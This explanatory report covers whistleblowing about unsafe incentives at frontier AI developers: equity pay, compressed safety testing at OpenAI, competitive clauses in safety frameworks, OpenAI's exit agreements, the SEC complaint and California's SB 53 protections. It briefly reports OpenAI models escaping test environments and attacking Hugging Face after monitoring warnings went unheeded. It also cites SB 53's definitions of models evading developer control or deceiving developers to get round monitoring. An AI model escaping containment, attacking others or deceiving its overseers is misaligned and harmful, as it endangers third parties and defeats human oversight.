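# Reporting unsafe incentives at AI developers to regulators

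## Reporting a problem that lies in incentives, not in one incident

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. California's law sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their models before release to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They largely decide for themselves how much testing is enough, and outsiders see little of the process, so governments depend on insiders for much of what they learn. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, named whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations among the main ways to make the industry more transparent.

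Insiders may see a specific incident, such as a model escaping its test environment or a company hiding a result. They may also see an incentive problem, a feature of how a developer operates or competes (pay, deadlines, rivalry) that makes many unsafe decisions likely. Someone reporting an incident can usually give a date, a system and a consequence, while someone reporting an incentive problem has a few ordinary documents, such as the terms of a bonus, two versions of a test schedule and an email in which a manager overrules an objection. Each document could have an innocent explanation; companies often revise schedules, for example. The report therefore depends on the pattern across the documents and on a judgement about what that pattern will lead to.

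When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained about how the company set its priorities rather than about a single incident. Leike had co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total.

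Complaints about incentives are hard to prove. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, objected to a company post that defended "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems in steps and fixing faults as they appear. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Fortune, 2025). Incentive problems almost never come with such evidence, because by the time danger is imminent, there is an incident to report.

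### Pay

Frontier developers pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares, options or other claims on the company's value. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders, cites self-reported figures for engineers at Anthropic. Their median total pay was about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57%, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, was equity.

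Equity usually vests, which means that employees come to own it in instalments by staying. On a common four-year schedule at American technology companies, nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the grant does, and the rest vests monthly. An employee with a grant of 4,800 shares who loses the job after eighteen months keeps 1,800 (1,200 from the first anniversary and six monthly portions of 100) and forfeits 3,000. If the share price has risen steeply since the grant, the forfeited shares may be worth far more than the salary.

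So vesting gives employees more to lose by annoying their employer. Shares they already own can also affect them, even if nobody threatens them, because the shares gain or lose value with the company's fortunes. A delay that sends customers to a rival costs every employee who holds shares. While a company is private, employees may also have to wait for it to arrange a sale. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one such sale in 2025, when Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people with at least two years at the company, to a limit of $2 million each, at a price based on a valuation of $61.5 billion. By the time Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put its expected value at more than $1 trillion.

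These numbers establish a motive, but they do not show that equity changed any particular safety decision. Some employees resist the financial incentive, though a regulator can't rely on finding such people in every team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company later (its exit agreements at the time put even vested equity at stake). Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, posted in September 2026 that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

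### Deadlines

The evidence on deadlines is better, because people who took part in the testing have talked to reporters. Most of it concerns OpenAI.

The earliest detailed account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests into one week. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three sources said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new protocol for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date set by the leadership. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team responsible for the tests admitted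 that the timeline was compressed, but said that the team had completed every test and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach. Both sides accept that the testing was hurried but disagree about whether it was good enough, which is much harder for an outsider to settle.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. The report drew on eight sources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The complaint was also about the depth of testing. One way to learn how far a model could help a determined wrongdoer is to fine-tune it, or train it further on specialist material, and then let experts try it. This takes purpose-built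 data and money, and the newspaper found that OpenAI had done it only for older, weaker models. Some tests also used "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, instead of the version the public would get.

OpenAI's reply deserves some weight. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance of speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also described the checkpoints as nearly identical to the final models. If automation lets a company run the same tests in less time, a shorter schedule is not a sign of carelessness. Anyone who reports a cut in testing therefore needs to say which tests were dropped, as well as how many days were cut.

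The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others. The full report, carried by DT Next, includes the workers' claim that OpenAI introduced no further security protocols after the warning. It also quotes a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that OpenAI took all such concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and had since slowed some development. The emails are stronger evidence than recollections because they were written before the attack, but they don't show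 whether better monitoring would have prevented it.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026, saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, as People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports. He also argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", a line that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes via TechCrunch. The second remark is a clear example of a complaint about incentives, because he predicts failures without naming a specific one.

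Deadlines do sometimes give way to safety concerns, however. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass at each stage, said that these slow its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. But this followed a very public failure, and it is uncertain whether deadlines will keep giving way. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), about an earlier pause, one interviewee expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment.

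### Competition

Market pressure comes mostly from rivals. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. No manager at OpenAI can remove that pressure, and a regulator that fines one developer for hurrying does not change the others' release dates.

Developers have written this dependence into their own rules. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will require. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

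In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The prospectus for its share sale takes a similar position, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He takes the company to mean that it will accept outside evaluators whether or not its competitors do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also notes its claim that it would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI.

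The argument for such clauses isn't silly. If a dangerous capability is already on the market without safeguards, one more careful company holding back may protect nobody. But each developer can make the same argument about the others, and then safeguards everywhere drift towards those of the least careful company. Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, calls it a "race to the bottom" in the Hindustan Times article. (Some critics quoted there think the dangers overstated, and suspect that money explains part of the companies' talk of slowing down.)

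For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. Researchers and employees among them feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and cited a delay in training a recent model. That promise is compatible with the February revision only because "may" leaves the decision to the company.

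Under these clauses, a company that lowers a safeguard because a rival did may be following its own policy, which complicates matters for an employee who wants to report it.

### An invented example

In this invented case, an engineer at a frontier developer works on tests for dangerous capabilities. The plan for a new model allows six weeks for the tests. Then a rival announces a release date, and the developer moves its own launch forward to beat it, which leaves six days for the tests. Staff will receive a bonus if the model ships on time.

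The engineer objects in writing, and a manager replies that the date is fixed. Six days are enough for the automated tests but not for fine-tuning the model or bringing in outside biologists. The company's published framework promises testing before release but doesn't specify how many days. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the company has not clearly broken any rule. The engineer has the bonus terms, both schedules and the exchange with the manager.

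The bonus does not appear in the documented cases, where the sources blamed launch dates and rivals. The rest is close to what people at OpenAI have described.

### Who can receive the report

The engineer could take these papers to several recipients, who differ a good deal in what they can do.

| Recipient | What it can do | Difficulty with an incentive problem |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Restore the tests or pass the concern upwards | May have the same bonus and deadline |
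| Board | Delay the launch, change the terms of pay | Faces the same rivals and investors |
| Outside evaluator | Repeat or extend the tests, judge whether they were adequate | Usually works under contract and cannot compel the developer |
| Regulator | Investigate and enforce the law within its powers | Often needs a breach of law before it can act |
| Legislature | Question companies in public, change the law for all of them | Slow, and seldom able to stop one launch |
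| Public | Put pressure on the company and on officials | Has no legal powers; the reporter has little protection |

The manager and the board are internal channels. In the emails described by The New York Times, the people who received the warning also wanted the models out on time, which shows how an internal report can fail. Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous internal channel that is independent of executives and the legal team, ideally under the board. OpenAI has a board committee on safety and security that may oversee its decisions about risk. If someone informed it, a committee like that could in principle ask why six weeks became six days.

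An external channel leads to a body outside the company with legal powers, such as a state attorney general or the EU AI Office. That body may not be ready to use its powers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), commenting on an early version of the California study in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, urged the state to set up a secure hotline or office for AI disclosures, because otherwise nobody might be responsible for processing them. Ganz and Koch add that the agency needs technical staff. Such staff matter more for a report about a test schedule than for one about a forged certificate, since someone has to judge what six days of testing can miss.

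A legislature is the only recipient on the list that can change the rules for every developer in its territory, though it can't easily intervene in a particular launch. Members of Congress have taken up insiders' concerns before. In 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after current and former employees published an open letter about the race to build human-level AI.

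Going public is the riskiest option for the engineer. International good practice is to protect people who do so when the danger is urgent or when wrongdoing continues without a response, but Ganz and Koch call such protection unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend introducing it there.

Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This is encouraging about insiders in general, but fraud is illegal, and investigators who receive a report of it know what to look for. Reports of unsafe incentives may not have these advantages.

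### The violation standard and the danger standard

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Such punishment, whether dismissal, demotion or loss of equity, is called retaliation. Laws use two main tests to decide which reports qualify.

Under the violation standard, a report must concern a suspected breach of law. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, uses this standard. It covers reports of violations of state, federal or local law, whether the employee makes them to a government agency or inside the company.

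The danger standard protects people who report a reasonable belief that the public is in serious danger, even if the conduct they report is legal. Bullock and Arnold collect several examples. The whistleblower law for federal employees covers evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and Illinois has similar wording. A federal statute for railway workers protects good-faith reports of hazardous conditions. A 2025 Colorado bill would have protected AI employees who reported a substantial risk to public safety, even if the developer was breaking no law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies a form of this test to frontier developers.

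The choice of test can decide whether someone who reports an incentive problem is protected, because AI law is young and may have no rule about the conduct. Under the violation standard, the engineer would have to say which law forbids six days of testing. If no law does, the company may be free to dismiss the engineer for reporting. The choice hardly matters for many incidents, because a developer that conceals a serious accident has probably both broken a law and endangered people.

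A compromise would be to protect reports that a company has broken its own safety policy. The draft of the California study seemed to lean towards this, and Bullock and Arnold argued against it. Such a law would punish companies for making strong promises, because a developer that had committed itself to six weeks could face protected reports that one with no commitments would avoid.

The danger standard serves the engineer better, though not perfectly. The engineer doesn't have to prove the danger. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would believe the same, and a specialist in testing is well placed to meet that requirement. The word "specific" is harder to satisfy. The engineer can say that the shortened schedule leaves out the tests most likely to reveal whether the model helps with biological weapons, but not that the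 model does help, because the company cut the tests that would have shown it.

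## OpenAI's exit agreements and the reporting policies that followed

A contract can frighten people out of making a report that the law protects. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release giving up legal claims against the company. The release included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise OpenAI, with no end date. Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox that former staff would break the agreement merely by acknowledging that it existed (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

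Many technology companies make staff promise to keep information confidential. OpenAI's terms were unusual because departing employees who did not sign risked losing their vested equity. Employees normally keep that equity when they leave, whatever they go on to say about the company. Under OpenAI's terms, the employee in the earlier vesting example could have lost the 1,800 vested shares too. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat of this kind "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider (2024).

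Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. He estimated that the equity at stake would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI but not to publish its documents, because he had promised confidentiality when he joined. The engineer in the invented example would face the same limit after leaving on similar terms. She could say that the company hurries its tests, but she might break a confidentiality agreement if she showed a journalist the two schedules.

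### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

Vox published its first report in mid-May 2024, within days of Jan Leike's resignation. On Saturday 18 May, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked papers that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider reported that they included incorporation documents signed by Altman and dated 10 April 2023, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them to suggest that he did know. The signature shows that Altman approved the documents, but not that he read every provision in them.

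OpenAI reversed its position the next day, writing to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles (2024). It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses and to drop them from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then. The release covered most former staff, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), with an exception for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

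A threat to take back shares can work even if the company never carries it out, because it affects people when they decide whether to sign. OpenAI may well never have taken back any shares, but nobody can count the criticisms that people kept to themselves after signing.

Like OpenAI, Meta has restricted what former staff can say. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book, Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how she appeared on stage in London in late 2025 and stayed silent whenever the conversation came near the company.

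### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two had ties to Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that the companies' special governance structures were not enough to change that. Governments could require little information from the companies, so employees were among the few people able to hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stopped employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. They objected that ordinary whistleblower law, whose violation standard would have applied to them, didn't solve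 the problem because it focuses on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks.

They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
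3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

By then, OpenAI had largely conceded the first demand for its own staff. The fourth demand goes furthest, but the signatories limited it. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first, and they agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

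Whether the third and fourth demands are reasonable depends largely on what counts as a secret. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defines trade secrets as information that would help another organisation copy a system and would take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is a much wider category that includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive edge. By these definitions, the engineer's papers are confidential but mostly not trade secrets. A rival would gain little from knowing that a test took six days, though the launch date might be useful to it.

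### The complaint to the SEC

Insiders could also challenge the agreements through the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American law on the sale of shares and other investments. According to a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, people who volunteer original information can receive an award if it leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The programme also offers them confidentiality and the right to sue an employer that retaliates.

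The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 to stop companies from contracting out of its whistleblower programme. Paragraph (a), reproduced by FindLaw, forbids anyone to hinder a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a suspected breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for certain information that lawyers hold about their clients.

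The threat alone is therefore enough to break the rule, which made the rule well suited to OpenAI's case. In June 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC. Their lawyers followed it on 1 July with a letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, which became public on 13 July. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements prohibited employees from speaking to the SEC about violations, made them waive any award, and required the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities. Transformer reports that OpenAI insisted its policy was never meant to bar disclosures to regulators.

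The lawyers argued that the SEC should act even though OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms. They pointed to KBR, an engineering company that the SEC had sanctioned in 2015 over a confidentiality statement despite KBR's agreement to amend it. ABC News reported their request for swift and aggressive enforcement in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

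The SEC's whistleblower protection rule applied to OpenAI even though it was a private company. In September 2023, the SEC settled charges against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, over separation agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower awards (SEC, 2023). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* counted 22 such agreements and called it the first case of its kind against a private company. Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the authority to write a rule that applies to any "person". The National Law Review found one decision on this question, in which a federal court in New York rejected the challenge.

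On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblowing, wrote to Altman about the complaint. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had requested its permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The last question was useful because, if the agreements required consent, records of the requests would show whether anyone had asked for it and how OpenAI had replied. Grassley also raised the hurried testing of GPT-4o, so complaints about both deadlines and contracts reached Congress.

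Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No public charge or settlement seems to have followed. The SEC usually keeps its inquiries confidential, so it may have investigated and dropped the matter, or never opened an investigation.

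The SEC still enforces the rule, but with low fines. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 because 148 former employees had signed agreements waiving whistleblower awards. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that the fine suggests a rate of $1,000 per contract and is far below many earlier penalties. At that rate, a developer with a thousand such agreements would pay $1 million, about the value of a few years' equity for one well-paid engineer. A fine as small as Foot Locker's would also be below the threshold for a whistleblower award, so anyone who reported only the contracts would receive no award.

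### What securities law can and cannot reach

In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, presented the case as one about safety, stating that OpenAI's contracts blocked employees from raising AI safety concerns with federal regulators. But Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, and a model that might help someone make a biological weapon does not in itself violate that law.

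An employee can sometimes report a safety concern as a possible securities violation. Suppose the engineer's company told investors that it tests every model thoroughly before launch. That statement might be misleading if the testing consisted of six days of automated tests, and a company that raises money with misleading statements may be committing fraud. The engineer could then take the schedules to the SEC as evidence, and the company could not lawfully use a confidentiality agreement to prevent it.

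Such a case would be hard to win, as an unrelated one from Pennsylvania illustrates. In May 2026 a federal court dismissed the SEC's fraud claims against two fund managers who had not told investors about interest-free loans they had taken from the fund. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, one reason was that the investors already knew of the fund's cash problems, so telling them about the loans would not have significantly changed the total information available to them. Another was that the SEC had not shown that the managers meant to deceive, since they had acted on professional advice. The court thought that the managers might have broken the fund's operating agreement, but that this did not violate securities law.

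An AI developer could similarly argue that investors already knew it was racing its rivals, and that its managers honestly believed automation had made six days enough, which is similar to what OpenAI said about its faster tests in 2025. It could add that breaching its own safety framework is not automatically a fraud on shareholders.

The remedy is also a poor fit, because a company can satisfy securities law by telling investors about a danger without reducing it. The SEC could penalise the engineer's employer for a false statement or make it correct the record, but it has no power to order another five weeks of biological testing. Securities law protects investors, who may be content with an early launch.

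### When a developer sells shares to the public

Anthropic has filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI is still privately held. Listing would give employees stronger protection in some respects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people at listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, whether they report it to a supervisor or to the government. The SEC programme, by contrast, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in 2018. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to give employees a way to complain anonymously about accounting and auditing.

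A listed company also has to make many more public statements, which employees can compare with what happens inside. If its annual report describes a six-week testing process and the actual process is shorter, the engineer has something specific to report.

However, a well-drafted prospectus makes such comparisons less damaging. Anthropic already tells investors in its prospectus, on Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. An investor who bought shares after reading that could hardly claim to have been deceived if Anthropic then set a launch date in response to a rival's. Listing therefore helps less with a company that admits its incentives than with one that hides them. It may also add to the pressure not to delay a launch, since public shareholders can punish a delay by selling the same day.

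### The case for reporting inside the company

Companies have good reasons to prefer that staff come to them first, and the most practical is speed. In the invented example, the tests last six days. A manager or board member could restore the schedule in an afternoon, but no agency could receive a complaint, understand it and act within six days.

According to Transformer, executives are right to fear that staff might release trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing, or that the company might become unmanageable. Reports can also contain technical details that would be dangerous for anyone to have. A thorough account of how a model failed a biological test might explain how to get the same help from it, and few outside bodies can store such a document safely. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, argues that good internal systems catch problems early and make staff more loyal.

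Most whistleblowers seem to raise concerns internally first. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025) cites data from the SEC's whistleblower programme, in which three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to address the matter within their organisations. AIWI expects the same at AI companies, where researchers are used to debating and many concerns are less clear-cut than bribery or false accounts.

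That figure covers only people who later went to the SEC and whose information led to large sanctions. It leaves out anyone whose manager fixed the problem and anyone who gave up after the first attempt. It does show that successful whistleblowers rarely bypassed the company, contrary to a common suspicion about them. But it can't be used to estimate how often internal reports work, because if anything it counts the cases where they failed.

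### Which companies publish a policy

In July 2025 AIWI found that five of six leading AI companies did not publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The other five said they had internal reporting channels and protection against retaliation, but outsiders could not read the terms.

AIWI launched a campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. More than twenty organisations supported the campaign, including Transparency International and the Government Accountability Project. AIWI asked for two levels of openness. Level 1 is the policy itself, including who and what it covers, where reports go, how long an investigation takes, and what keeps the investigators independent. Level 2 is evidence that the policy works, such as the number of reports and their outcomes, retaliation complaints,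 surveys of staff trust in the system, and independent audits. No major AI company published any Level 2 data at the time.

Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. In December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish its policy, apparently without a scandal or a regulator forcing it to, which would reduce the number of companies without a public policy from five to four. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, replied when Transformer asked whether they would be willing to publish theirs. Since January 2026 SB 53 has also required large frontier developers in California to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which makes it harder for them to treat internal reporting as a private matter.

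AIWI sees no legitimate reason for secrecy, since these policies contain procedures and guarantees but no trade secrets. This argument is convincing for Level 1, but Level 2 needs more care, because a small company that disclosed a single complaint about biological testing might effectively identify the person who made it. Publishing combined totals for several years would largely avoid this problem.

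AIWI also offers to help companies improve their channels. Several members of its coalition, including The Signals Network and the National Whistleblower Center, also work with whistleblowers in other industries. AIWI or a similar organisation could be a useful first contact for the engineer, as long as the engineer shared no confidential details. It could explain which laws might apply before the engineer wrote anything down, and unlike the company's lawyers, it would have no duty to the company.

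### Who receives a report, and what it may be about

OpenAI's policy sends reports through its legal team. Transformer criticised this as a major conflict of interest, because the same lawyers would defend the company if a dispute became public. It also found that the policy was general and offered few specific guarantees. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so under American law the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Dismissal could cost them large future payouts.

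Who receives a report matters even more when the problem is an incentive than when it is an incident. A lawyer who hears that someone has stolen money knows what to investigate, but one who hears that a bonus is making people hurry will probably check whether the bonus is legal, find that it is, and close the file. The complaint needs to reach someone who can change the bonus, which in practice means senior executives or the board. That is presumably why the Right to Warn signatories listed the board first among the bodies that an anonymous process should reach.

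Anonymity is also hard to provide here. Perhaps a dozen people would know both versions of the engineer's test schedule, and only one of them has already objected in writing, so the company would soon work out who had called a hotline even if it withheld the caller's name. The engineer therefore has to rely mostly on protection against retaliation.

It is doubtful whether a company's whistleblowing policy covers complaints about pay or deadlines. AIWI pointed out that an employee who reports a breach of the company's own safety framework has no protection unless the policy expressly includes such breaches and gives employees rights they can enforce in court. A complaint about a bonus that breaches no safety commitment is even less likely to be covered. A company could fix this by adding one sentence that extends the policy to pay, targets or schedules that an employee reasonably believes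 are making serious safety failures more likely.

Staff would still need to trust the policy. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many don't know, understand or believe in their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking how it worked. Another didn't expect to be fired for using it, but did expect "subtle, indirect consequences". These are a few anonymous remarks collected by an organisation that campaigns on the subject, so they aren't enough to establish how common such fears are. The fears are consistent with the history of the exit agreements, however. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever its merits, is unlikely to have reduced them.

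### What independent ratings measure

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

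The scheme places speak-up culture under "risk culture", one of six headings within risk governance. The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, but a company combining the best existing commitments would have scored 75%, the highest such figure among the four areas assessed. Companies could therefore improve their governance without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues note that in other dangerous industries, internal auditors and risk executives help to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

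The scores measure documents, however, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment existed more than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company may also describe its hotline in a staff handbook that the raters never see. Anthropic, for example, had the highest score of the twelve in a year when it published no whistleblowing policy until at least December.

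OpenAI was the only company to pass AIWI's test of openness in 2025, but AIWI noted that it had judged only whether policies were public, not whether they were good. By then, OpenAI's testers had told the Financial Times that testing periods had been cut to a few days. To learn whether a reporting channel works for complaints like theirs, someone would have to track several such complaints from the first email to the final decision and see whether any launch date changed. No company has published the data needed to do this.

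## California's protections for employees of frontier developers

Until 2026, AI companies in California could largely decide whether to run a channel for safety concerns and which concerns to accept. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made some of this mandatory. One chapter of the act requires developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Another adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect employees who report that a developer has broken those rules or is endangering the public. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text.

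### Who may report, and about what

The new sections protect a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death, injury or loss of property follows.
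- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or dies.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, since that work helps protect the weights, while a narrow one would include only the few specialists in catastrophic risk. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but a court may have to decide. The engineer in the invented example tests models for dangerous capabilities, so she should qualify on either reading.

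A covered employee can report that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's transparency chapter. In both cases, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or violation, and an employee who is reasonably mistaken is still protected.

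The danger must meet the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model must cause the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Under section 1107.2, a fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion. The definition covers all of a frontier developer's "foundation models", including those trained with less computing power than the frontier threshold.

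### Who may receive the report

Outside the company, the act protects reports to the Attorney General or to a federal authority. Inside it, the act protects reports to anyone senior enough to direct the employee, such as a manager, and to a fellow covered employee who has the power to investigate the problem or put it right.

The engineer may therefore have already made a protected disclosure when she objected in writing to her manager, depending on what she wrote. "Six days is too short" is a complaint about a schedule. If she wrote that the new schedule drops the tests most likely to reveal that the model can help with biological weapons, and explained why the previous model's results made that worrying, she disclosed information about a danger. Telling a colleague would not count unless that colleague had the power to investigate. Even an in-house lawyer might be the wrong recipient for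 a report of danger if the lawyer has no authority over her and no responsibility for safety incidents.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the act for not specifying whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, or whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The ambiguity about the Attorney General hardly matters, because the act elsewhere gives California's Attorney General duties over these reports, and the federal one would be a federal authority anyway. Whether members of Congress count could matter a good deal to an employee who writes to a senator. The act does not include journalists among the recipients of protected reports, and it makes no exception for imminent danger.

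### Contracts and notices

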